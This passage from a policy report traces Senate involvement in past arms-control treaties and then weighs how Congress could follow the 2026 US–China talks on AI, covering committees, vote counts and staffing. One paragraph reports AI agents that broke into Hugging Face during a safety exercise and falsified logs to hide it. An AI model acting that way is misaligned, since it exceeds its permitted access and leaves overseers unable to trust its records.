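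Roth thinks the original group worked because its members believed arms control could serve American interests and "wanted the group to succeed". If he is right, their attitude at the start explains much of their later support. He also concedes it is hard to show how much influence the group had, because both parties valued arms control when the group was most active.

### What the statistical studies measure

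Political scientists have studied larger samples of treaties, but the main statistical study leaves out early involvement. Kelley and Pevehouse's *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* covers 352 treaties among three or more countries that the United States had signed since 1945 and that still needed the Senate's consent in 1967 or later. Presidents sent 320 of them to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate took about two more years on average to consent, and the United States ratified roughly three-quarters of the 352.

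They used survival models, which estimate how long something takes to happen and can include treaties still waiting when the data end. One model covered the time from a treaty's signature until the president sent it to the Senate, and the other covered the time from then until the Senate consented. They reasoned that a treaty with enough votes can still stall because the president and Senate leaders would rather spend their limited time on something else.

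The results mostly fit this idea. Presidents took longer to submit treaties when their own party held more seats in Congress, presumably because they had a better chance of passing domestic laws. Treaties that needed a further law to carry them out took about 40 percent longer to win consent. The Senate also moved more slowly when the Committee on Foreign Relations had a more conservative chairman. Kelley and Pevehouse cite similar earlier findings that conservatives were more likely to add reservations (Auerswald and Maltzman, 2003) and that conservative chairmen delayed treaties (Krutz and Peake, 2009).

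Neither model includes a variable for whether senators received briefings, observed the talks or joined the delegation. The sample also excludes treaties between two countries, such as the INF Treaty, START and New START, and trade agreements that both houses approve by majority vote. Still, the study suggests that besides colleagues who will vote for a treaty, a president may need senior senators who will spend time on it. Early involvement might lead senior senators to do that, but nobody has tested this with these data.

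### Why a dove may need more help

Kreps and colleagues do not measure early involvement either, but their theory suggests why it might matter more to some presidents than to others. They argue that a dove could have opened relations with China, but would have had to concede more than a hawk like Richard Nixon to win support at home. This revises the old idea that only a hawk could have done it, since nobody would suspect him of being soft on communism.

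Their mathematical model begins with how much military spending a politician wants:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of resources that the politician's country spends on its military, f is the rival's share, and U is how satisfied the politician is. The first part is what remains for other uses. The fraction is the country's share of whatever the two rivals are competing over, and g is how much the politician values that. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. A politician is most satisfied when m is √(g × f) − f.

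Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rival spends 4 percent and the United States spends 6 percent. A dove with g = 0.16 would like the United States to spend 4 percent, while a hawk with g = 0.36 would like 8 percent. Now the president signs a treaty that requires the rival to cut its spending to 1 percent and the United States to cut its own to 5 percent. The hawk wants the American cut only if the rival will comply, in which case his ideal falls to 5 percent. The dove would welcome the American cut even if the rival cheated.

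An ordinary senator has no good way to judge whether the rival will comply. If a hawkish president signs the treaty, the signature is evidence that the treaty is safe. A dovish president's signature is much weaker evidence, so the senator looks to a colleague who specializes in defense and has seen the intelligence. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than other senators and may dislike even a safe treaty. The president can win their support by offering a concession, usually more military spending in an area the treaty does not cover.

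Even a purchased endorsement can inform other senators, because the specialist would charge more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one. If the price were $5 billion for a safe treaty and $20 billion for a dangerous one, a senator who saw the president pay $5 billion could infer that the treaty was safe. This works only if other senators can see the payment. A private understanding between the president and a senator during the talks might win that senator's vote, but it would not reassure anyone else in the same way.

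The theory fits the weak pattern in the first table, where early involvement made a visible difference only for Democratic presidents. Observers could be the informed colleagues whom other senators consult. But Kreps and colleagues doubt that presidents can settle a senator's demands early. A president may bring an important senator into the talks and meet his demands there, but the senator can still demand more after the signing. Kyl had stated his demand for nuclear modernization by June 2009, and the administration was still bargaining with him about it in November 2010. Early bargains do sometimes hold, however. Tom Connally and Arthur Vandenberg got the wording they wanted in the North Atlantic Treaty and then supported it.

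The evidence for the theory consists of two comparisons between presidents. Nixon and George W. Bush easily won approval for their arms agreements, whereas Jimmy Carter and Barack Obama had to offer more defense spending. Carter came close to a deal on SALT II before a series of crises made it too difficult. Each comparison pairs a Republican with a Democrat who held office some years later, so it is hard to separate the effect of being a dove from the effects of other changes in politics.

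### Other explanations for the votes

The added spending may explain much of New START's Republican support. Besides the money for the weapons complex, the resolution in the Congressional Record required the president to certify that he intended to modernize or replace the country's bombers, land-based missiles and missile submarines, and to promise to maintain the industry that makes rocket motors. Utah has a large part of that industry, and its two Republican senators split, with Robert Bennett voting yes and Orrin Hatch voting no. The promise may have helped persuade Bennett, but it was not enough to win Hatch's vote.

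Kyl doesn't fit the theory well, since the administration bargained mainly with him and he voted no. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation plausibly argues that supporters used their negotiations with Kyl to show other Republicans that the administration was serious about maintaining the arsenal. Kyl's position in the Working Group had helped make him known as an expert on the subject. If the Center is right, early involvement and the offer of money were partly the same process, and it may be a mistake to ask which of them won the votes.

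Polarization explains some of the failures better than a lack of consultation does. According to figures from Kreps and colleagues, 76 percent of the Republican senators who voted in 1963 supported a treaty banning most nuclear tests, but only 7 percent supported a complete ban in 1999. The second treaty went further and was rushed to the floor, but both presidents were Democrats, and so large a drop suggests that the parties had moved apart. Every Republican who voted supported the Moscow Treaty in 2003, but only a third supported New START in 2010, although New START had inspections and the earlier treaty did not.

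Republicans may have distrusted Democratic presidents on defense or may not have wanted to give them a victory. These motives are hard to tell apart, and they have the same effect in the model. START II offers a small clue because George H. W. Bush signed it and Clinton was in office when the Senate voted. About 91 percent of Republicans supported it, so in 1996 most were willing to give a Democratic president a success if one of their own had negotiated the terms. But a year later, only 29 of 55 Republicans voted for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Bush had also signed.

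In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor of a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, five votes short of the two-thirds needed for approval. The convention had nothing to do with weapons, so fear of a dovish president can't explain its defeat. It failed even though Dole, a respected former Republican leader who had helped found the Observer Group, came to the Senate floor in a wheelchair to support it.

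The INF Treaty and START may have passed mainly because senators liked what was in them. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 101st Congress* (1990) records a 98 to 0 vote for the treaty that settled Germany's status after the Cold War. Governments had negotiated it in about four months, which left senators little time to follow the talks. The Observer Group did follow the talks on conventional forces in Europe, and the Senate approved the resulting treaty by 90 to 4 in 1991. Senators of that period seem to have approved popular security treaties by large majorities whether or not they had long to prepare.

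Public pressure probably had less to do with New START's approval. Kreps and colleagues cite a December 2010 survey in which most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. A senator could have opposed it without many voters noticing.

A large final majority can also include senators who had earlier doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Clears Way to START Approval* reported that sixteen senators voted to postpone when START would take effect, yet only six opposed the treaty in the end. In 2010 the Senate voted 67 to 28 to end debate on New START, with 11 Republicans in favor, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 292*. The result was hardly in doubt after that, and 13 Republicans voted for the treaty itself.

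Agreements that never reach a vote distort the record most. Nearly 90 of the treaties Kelley and Pevehouse studied, about a quarter, remained unfinished, and presidents had never sent 32 treaties to the Senate. Presidents can also avoid the Senate altogether. Setear, in *The President’s Rational Choice of a Treaty’s Preratification Pathway*, points out that a president who seeks approval risks delay, changes to the text and defeat. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years Obama used treaties far less often than earlier presidents but made executive agreements at about the usual rate.

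Kelley and Pevehouse doubt that presidents often change an agreement's form to get it approved, because officials usually settle the form when talks begin, largely by custom. But a president who expects trouble can choose an executive agreement at the start or decide not to negotiate at all, and either choice keeps a difficult case off the list of treaties.

### A test that could separate the explanations

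A fair test would include every negotiation that the State Department authorized over several decades, even those that produced no agreement, instead of only agreements that reached a vote. One team would record who in Congress took part and when, without knowing the result. Another would rate how difficult approval looked before anyone in Congress became involved, perhaps using senators' votes on the most similar earlier treaty. An agreement would count as a success only if Congress approved it within, say, five years of signing.

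The researchers would also need to know each senator's position before the talks, at signature and at the final vote, because the timing of any change would help distinguish between the explanations.

| If this mattered most | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Early involvement | Participants move toward the treaty during the talks, more than similar colleagues do |
| Side payments | Support rises after the president offers money or other concessions, including among senators who took no part |
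| A hawkish president | Support depends on who signed, even if another president is in office at the vote |
| Polarization | Support depends on which party holds the White House at the vote |
| Popular content | Senators of both parties support the treaty from the start, whether or not they took part |

Even this test might not separate the effect of taking part from the reasons leaders chose certain senators. A lottery would solve that problem. If twenty Republicans volunteered to observe a negotiation and there were ten places, their leader could draw names, and researchers could compare the two groups later. But to detect a gap as small as the one on New START, 40 percent versus 31 percent, researchers would normally want about 440 senators in each group, which would take 44 treaties at ten places per treaty.

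Party leaders would probably not agree to it anyway, because they want to choose people they trust. Historians could do a smaller version with old records by matching the Observer Group's attendance lists and travel reports with party leaders' private vote counts, to see whether senators changed their minds soon after a briefing or only when the administration offered them something.

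## Congress and the US–China talks on AI in 2026

By early December 2026, the Trump administration's talks with China on artificial intelligence had produced no announced agreement that Congress would have to approve. Members can therefore still influence the terms before the two governments settle on a text. But they first need to know what the governments are discussing, and the administration has put little of that in writing.

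### From the May plan to the Shenzhen meeting

The plan for talks followed President Trump's visit to China in May. The news site Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two countries would work on best practices for keeping AI models away from "nonstate actors". Each government could agree to keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals without giving up any advantage over the other.

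By September the agenda also included accidents. In July, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster.

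Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Trump's late-September summit with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and focused on setting up a channel for AI emergencies. The White House announced the results in a fact sheet on the night of September 25. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with its next meeting due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The administration had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

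Experts who spoke to VOA before the November meeting expected modest results. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said that news of an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubted that relations between the two countries could support much more than they had agreed on in September. He said that China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to accept limits.

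Trump and Xi met again in November, when Trump went to Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks included this understanding.

The promise could be important or almost empty, depending on what "involved" means. The word covers both an officer who checks each target before a strike and one who approves a list of a thousand targets that a computer drew up overnight. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research group, welcomed the understanding but told VOA there were still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. In November 2024, Xi had made a narrower promise to President Biden that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the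 White House published it. Without a text for the new understanding, a senator has only Bessent's summary and cannot check whether China would describe the understanding the same way.

### What Congress has been told

None of these steps needed a vote in Congress. A president can agree to hold meetings or open a hotline on his own authority. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their first hotline in 1963. In 1987 they agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centers, which pass on notices of missile launches and similar events. The Senate did not vote on either agreement. But two members of the Observer Group, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had pressed for the centers for years, so senators could influence such an arrangement without approving it.

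It is unclear whether the administration has involved anyone from Congress in the AI talks. Neither Berkowitz's report on the September announcement nor VOA's report on the November understanding names a member or aide as a participant, but short news reports might not mention a private briefing.

A law in force since 2023 requires the State Department to send Congress monthly reports with the texts of binding agreements and significant non-binding arrangements. A written plan for the incident channel would probably fall under this law, unless the administration treated it as a military or intelligence matter. The Shenzhen understanding probably would not, because there seems to be no text to send. The reports cover only what officials have already concluded, so they give members no part in the negotiations.

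### What members have asked for

Senators disagreed about the talks from the beginning, though not along party lines. In May, James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's approach. Semafor quoted him as wanting the two countries to discuss limits "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who once worked at the State Department, was not opposed but wanted more details first. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China could be trusted and thought the talks would probably lead to the theft of American technology.

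A briefing might satisfy Kim, since he asked mainly for information. Blumenthal would be harder to persuade, because he expected the talks themselves to cause harm, and more frequent briefings would not remove that danger. Rules on what American participants may share with China could answer part of his objection.

House Democrats were more united, at least in public. On September 18, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and 28 colleagues wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), the letter had four aims:

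- shared safety standards and "red lines", or things neither country would allow
- a standing channel for emergencies and for reporting unusual events
- measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- discussions between American and Chinese researchers

The White House announced an emergency channel a week after the letter, but the letter probably had little influence on that decision. Bessent had already named the third aim as the purpose of the talks in May, and he began working on the channel with Chinese officials within about two days of the letter. Governments usually take longer than that to prepare for a summit. The letter is better evidence that many House Democrats would support what the administration was already doing.

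The signers may not agree on what should come next. Two of them, Greg Casar of Texas and Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, want to ban "superintelligence", by which they mean AI that could match or surpass human abilities. Ansari also wants to pause advanced AI development. The Byrd–Hagel resolution of 1997 had a similar weakness, since its supporters agreed on a short text but had very different treaties in mind.

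Senators wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before they expected him to meet Xi. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* reports that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, and 16 other senators asked for a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use the most advanced AI. They wanted the talks to cover human control of autonomous systems and technical ways to verify that each side kept its promises. This was much more than the administration had proposed. A letter sent the day before a summit can hardly change the agenda, so senators who write that late can mostly hope to influence the next meeting.

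Two weeks after the White House announced the incident channel, Senator Cantwell proposed a secure line to Beijing for AI emergencies, modeled on the hotline to Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* describes the line as part of a six-point plan that also called for binding safety standards and independent audits in the United States. Her plan and the administration's overlap most on the hotline, so it is probably the part that senators from both parties could most easily support.

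### The Liccardo–Kiley bill

Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, and Kevin Kiley, a California independent, have proposed writing aims for the talks into law. In a release carried by Targeted News Service on September 22, Liccardo's office said they would introduce the bill that day. It is unclear whether they did, and no text appears to be public. The House was due to leave Washington the week before and not return until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A committee was therefore unlikely to act on the bill soon. If Congress has not passed it by January 3, its sponsors will have to start again.

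IANS, an Indian news agency, gives the fullest description of the bill. It would direct the State Department and other agencies to seek binding safeguards with China on these subjects:

| Subject | What the negotiators would seek |
|---|---|
| Safety checks | Model testing and independent audits |
| Openness | Transparency and reporting of incidents |
| Compliance | Ways for each country to verify what the other does |
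| Emergencies | A direct hotline between the governments |
| American technology | Protection against "distillation", in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers to copy its abilities |

The talks would focus on the most serious dangers: people losing control of AI systems, systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend, major cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This narrow list leaves out issues on which the two governments are much less likely to agree, such as censorship.

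The bill would also remove legal barriers that keep American AI safety experts from holding narrowly defined discussions with Chinese experts. Liccardo argues that specialists have to work out shared measurements and tests before political leaders can usefully negotiate. The bill would authorize $100 million for this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models. The center would bring in experts from companies, universities and civil society. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law.

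Participants could not share companies' secrets, information useful for distillation, or sensitive details about cybersecurity and national security. This restriction partly answers Blumenthal's worry about theft, but it could make verification harder. To show that a model had passed a test, a developer might have to reveal how the model works or where it fails, and both could count as secrets. Arms inspectors have similar problems at missile factories, although missiles are easy to count.

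Under the bill, the State and Commerce departments would update Congress every month. That is more regular than most of the past consultation described in this report, but Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the administration's main public spokesman on the talks. Unless the sponsors add his department, members could receive monthly reports from officials who did not take part in them. As IANS describes it, the bill does not give members or their aides a place in the negotiations.

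The bill's aims resemble the negotiating objectives in trade law, but it does not appear to offer the president a fast vote or any other incentive to pursue them. Trump could therefore sign it and spend the $100 million while treating its instructions as advice, as earlier presidents have done with such orders. According to VOA, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so he might well ignore an instruction to seek binding rules.

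### Laws at home that the incident channel needs

Congress may have more influence over the channel through domestic law. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

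The best-known bill on shutting down dangerous AI is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order them to slow or shut down a system.

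But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. Triolo thinks an agent breaking into computers in the other country is one of the most likely reasons to use the channel with China. The bill could therefore miss the kind of incident the channel is for. Also, 15 days is a long time to wait before a warning.

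A broader House bill, the FRONTIER Act from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, covers audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors have not yet decided how far it should override state laws. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, opposes any federal standard that would stop states from going further.

The Senate has made less progress. Early in September, Semafor described a growing private consensus behind a bipartisan Senate bill on AI safety. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had failed to agree on its terms. Cruz said he was frustrated and that his committee could not edit a bill until after the election.

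AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 4, 2026) reported that mandatory incident reporting was among the leading proposals for the next Congress, but that lawmakers had not agreed on the main contents of a bill. In September, company leaders had signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relied largely on auditors. The administration may therefore have to depend on companies to report incidents voluntarily, and in time for it to tell China.

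### Who would follow the talks in the Senate

No single Senate committee covers everything the two governments might discuss. Foreign Relations handles treaties, Armed Services handles military AI, and Commerce handles most rules for technology companies, while the Treasury answers mainly to Finance and Banking. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a new committee in a letter to the two candidates for Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

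Hickenlooper (2026) wrote on November 19 that the Senate should consider a select committee on AI (one created for that particular subject) "that has the power and resources" to keep pace with the technology. It would add to the work of existing committees. His letter does not mention the talks with China, and it also recommends the committee as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Senators often write to party leaders like this, but the partisan appeal would be an awkward start for a body that also had to win Republican support for an agreement. Dole and Byrd, by contrast, gave each party five seats in the Observer Group even though Republicans controlled the Senate.

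Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both parties and both houses. He promised to pursue basic AI safety legislation in his first 100 days as leader, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026), and said the joint committee would leave lawmaking to existing committees. A joint committee would suit an agreement that needed both houses' approval, but a Senate committee would be enough for a treaty.

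Other senators were cautious about a new committee. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Ron Wyden of Oregon, who is about to become chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics" and know which subjects it would cover. Cruz said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Both have committee powers to protect, but Cruz's objection is also practical, because a new committee would need staff and time to learn a subject that Commerce has been working on for years. His objection applies less to Hickenlooper and Van Hollen's proposals, since neither would take over the existing committees' work.

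Schumer defeated Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on December 1 (Smith and Worcester 2026, *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge*). Before the vote, Schumer's spokeswoman had said that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairmen, which may mean that he prefers to rely on existing committees. But he had not ruled out a new one, and AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers were still undecided.

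Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 3, 2027, after gaining nine in the midterms, according to NPR's *Senate Democrats pick Chuck Schumer to serve as majority leader* (2026). That leaves 44 for Republicans. If every senator voted, an AI agreement would need these numbers:

| Route | Votes needed | If all 44 Republicans vote yes | If all 56 Democrats vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 | 23 Democrats | 11 Republicans |
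| Bill that opponents filibuster | 60 | 16 Democrats | 4 Republicans |

Trump would therefore need many Democrats to approve a treaty with China, even if every Republican senator supported it. The 17 senators who asked him for a formal agreement in September would not be enough. He would also need Schumer to schedule the vote and a Democratic chairman to move the treaty out of the Committee on Foreign Relations. Most Republican presidents who signed arms treaties were in a similar position, and a Democratic Senate approved Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty with 93 votes.

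Democrats will also control the House, with Hakeem Jeffries as Speaker, so they could pass a bill there with instructions for the talks over Republican objections. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could still veto the bill. They would not need his signature for a resolution creating a Senate committee on AI, but opponents could filibuster that too.

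## What an AI equivalent could look like

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its members could start following the talks with China in an organized way. So far they have published only parts of a plan. Hickenlooper and Van Hollen each proposed a committee, and Liccardo and Kiley proposed a list of aims with monthly updates. None of them has explained who would read the drafts, who would attend the talks, or how an agreement would come to a vote. Most of the details below are therefore invented, based on parts of older arrangements.

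### Which houses would vote

Treasury Secretary Bessent described the agenda in a November 10 speech, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Besides the incident channel, he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology.

These items could require different kinds of approval. The president can open the channel on his own authority. If the exchange on testing grew into shared standards, both houses would probably have to pass a law to make American companies follow them. A binding limit on military AI would probably go to the Senate as a treaty, because the Senate declared in 2010 that it expects any militarily significant limit on American arms to be made by treaty.

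Nobody can know in the first month which of these the talks will produce. A Senate group would be enough for a treaty. But if the agreement needed a law, House members who had not taken part would first study the terms after the governments had settled them. House Democrats showed with the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement that they are willing to reopen a signed text. Involving both houses from the start is safer, though not necessarily in one group.

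### Counting the votes

Hickenlooper said Democrats could hold at most 56 seats, and KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026) reports a final count of 56 to 44. A treaty would therefore still need at least 11 Republican votes if all 100 senators vote, plus one more for each Democrat who votes no.

Eleven is a quarter of the 44 Republicans. Earlier votes suggest how hard it might be to get that many.

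| If Republicans supported an AI treaty at the rate they supported | Republican votes out of 44 | Total with all 56 Democrats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test ban, 1999 (7%) | 3 | 59 | Fails by 8 |
| New START, 2010 (33%) | 15 | 71 | Passes, and could lose 4 Democrats |
| The Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 (53%) | 23 | 79 | Passes, and could lose 12 Democrats |

A Democrat was president during all three of those votes. Trump could probably win more Republican votes for his own treaty, but he might lose more Democratic ones. If three senators were absent, as in the New START vote, a treaty would need only 65 votes. It would then need nine Republican votes if the absent senators were all Republicans, or 12 if they were all Democrats.

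An agreement approved by statute would pass more easily in the House than in the Senate. Democrats won at least 259 House seats, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), so they could pass a bill alone even if 41 of them voted no. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Congress had already passed a trade-style law that guaranteed a vote on the agreement, 51 senators would be enough, which is five fewer than the Democrats have.

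However, that law would need Trump's signature, and before the election he said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a trade-style law that Trump opposed would need the same 11 Republican senators as a treaty, plus 31 House Republicans, before anyone had negotiated under it.

### Four ways to organize it

The Senate could pass a resolution creating a group modeled on the Observer Group of 1985. The president would have to agree to admit its members to the talks. The two houses could instead create a joint group, which would suit an agreement that both had to approve.

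Third, the Senate could add AI to the work of its National Security Working Group. An index entry, the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Senate National Security Working Group* (2025), suggests that the group still existed last year, though the Senate would have to check its membership and authority. Or Congress could pass a law like the 2015 trade act that sets negotiating objectives and guarantees a vote on the agreement.

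| Design | Speed | Legal force | Secrecy | Exposure to obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate observer group | Days, if no senator objects | None over the president | About a dozen members and their aides | A hostile co-chairman can dominate it |
| Joint House–Senate group | Weeks or months, since both houses must agree on one text | None over the president | More people, from two houses | Leaders of either house can stall it, but one senator has less influence |
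| National Security Working Group with AI added | Possibly the fastest, if its authority is current | None over the president | Some aides may already have clearances | Its members joined for other subjects, and some may oppose any agreement |
| Trade-style statute | Months to pass, then a quick final vote | The president loses the guaranteed vote if he ignores the terms | The aims are public, and many members can read drafts | High when Congress passes the law, low at the final vote |

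A new Senate group looks like the best start. It wouldn't need Trump's signature, and the leaders could choose its members with AI in mind. The Speaker could appoint a matching House group, and the two could share briefings without agreeing on a joint resolution. Using the Working Group instead would save some time, but it would bring back the arrangement in which Kyl and the administration ended up as opponents.

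The statute would still be worth offering. A guaranteed vote is most valuable to a president whose opponents control the congressional calendar, as Schumer and Jeffries will from January. Trump might accept objectives he disliked in return for a vote they could not easily block, though he would remember that the House suspended its deadline for voting on the Colombian agreement in 2008. If he refused, the Senate could still state its aims in a resolution, as it did in the Vandenberg Resolution of 1948.

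### Who would belong

The Treasury has led the talks, so a group drawn only from the Committee on Foreign Relations, which oversees the State Department, would oversee the wrong department. A Senate group of twelve could include one Democrat and one Republican from each of five committees: Finance, Foreign Relations, Commerce, Armed Services and Intelligence. Each party leader would add one more senator. The Banking Committee would also have a reasonable claim to a seat because it handles export controls, and either leader could choose a senator from it.

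The Senate Armed Services Committee has a strong claim to be involved in negotiations because of the Shenzhen understanding. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the committee approved a defense bill in June with rules that emphasize human judgment in using autonomous weapons. The bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Senators who wrote both instructions would want to know what Trump had promised Xi about human control.

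So many House committees have a claim to a seat that including them all would make the group unwieldy. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page AI package that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors split it into 11 bills to avoid this, and none had reached the floor by mid-September. The Speaker could instead choose members from the last Congress's bipartisan AI task force. It had 24 members, according to Broadband Breakfast, and those still in the House already know the subject.

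Choosing skeptics is harder. In 2013, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation advised leaders to pick senators who were "serious about the process". That is sensible, but seriousness is difficult to judge beforehand, and Kyl could have seemed serious in April 2009. It may be more useful to consider whether negotiators could address a senator's objection. They could partly address Blumenthal's fear of technology theft, for example, but no wording would satisfy a senator who opposes any agreement with China.

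Some likely skeptics have already explained their concerns. In November 2025, Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Tom Cotton led a resolution on preserving the American lead in AI. *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance* (2025), published by Coons's office, quotes him as saying that American prosperity and safety "rests on our ability to win the AI race". Senators who hold this view might still accept an agreement on incident notices, which would not slow American companies down, but they would probably fight a limit on model capabilities.

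A leader might also include one committed opponent, though not as a co-chairman, because the opponent would attack the agreement anyway and colleagues would notice his exclusion. One congressional staff member, recalling Kyl, told the Federation of American Scientists that if members don't want to reach an agreement, "the mechanism won't get them there". Even a group that worked well could not supply enough votes by itself. If all six of its Republicans supported a treaty, at least five others would still be needed, so the leaders should choose people whom colleagues tend to follow.

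### Staff, secrets and drafts

Each member would need an aide, and the group would need three or four technical specialists, because few people on Capitol Hill can tell whether a safety test measures what its designers claim. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has such specialists, but it would probably also advise the negotiators, and Congress would then rely on the center to check its own work. It would be better to borrow them from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. Former AI company researchers may know the most, but they would have to give up any shares in their old employers.

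Members of Congress can see classified information because of their office, but aides need security clearances, which can take months, so the leaders would have to start with aides who already have them. One cleared aide or specialist should attend all the technical sessions, if the administration agrees. Congress probably couldn't require this, given the Justice Department's 1990 opinion.

Companies will worry, with some reason, about telling senators anything. The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a company could do little if a senator read its secrets aloud on the floor. The group could limit the harm by giving people different levels of access. Senators would learn what a test found and how serious it was, while only the technical staff would see how to reproduce a dangerous result. Nobody in the group would receive a model's weights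 (the numbers that make up a trained model) or details of security flaws that a company had not yet fixed.

The information could also be worth money. AI-related stocks fell around the world in September after company leaders called for slower development, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Someone who knew a week early that the two governments were about to restrict testing could profit by trading those stocks. Members and aides in the group should agree not to trade them.

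Access to drafts matters more than the number of briefings. The group could see each American proposal ten days before the Chinese side does, or two days in an emergency. Members would read it in a secure room and leave their notes there. Negotiators would answer all written comments in writing, including those they rejected. This would make it harder for senators to claim that nobody had asked them, or for the administration to count a meeting as consultation after ignoring everything they said.

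### Writing down what leaders say

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI in two different ways in one CNBC interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version covers choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to start a campaign.

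The Chinese version was different again. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, as reporting that Xi spoke of working together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", a phrase that does not mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted more than a week after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

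A useful rule would require an official who attended a meeting between the leaders to write down, within five working days, what each side promised, whether the United States considers those promises binding, and where the Chinese account differs. The group would keep a copy. If a senator's vote depended on one of these promises, the senator should also get an official to repeat it at a hearing, so that the Senate's 1988 condition on interpreting treaties would cover it.

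This would go further than a request from the Senate AI Working Group, four senators from both parties who published a plan for AI policy in 2024. They encouraged the executive branch to share with Congress any AI-related memorandums of understanding it has with other countries. Because a memorandum is a written document, that request would not cover a promise two presidents make in conversation. The administration could try the five-day rule almost immediately, since Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

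### Three sample objectives

The senators' September letter to Trump, which the Senate Commerce Committee publicized, and the reports of the Liccardo–Kiley bill name subjects for the talks, but neither includes wording a negotiator could put in an agreement. These examples are invented.

| Subject | Sample objective |
|---|---|
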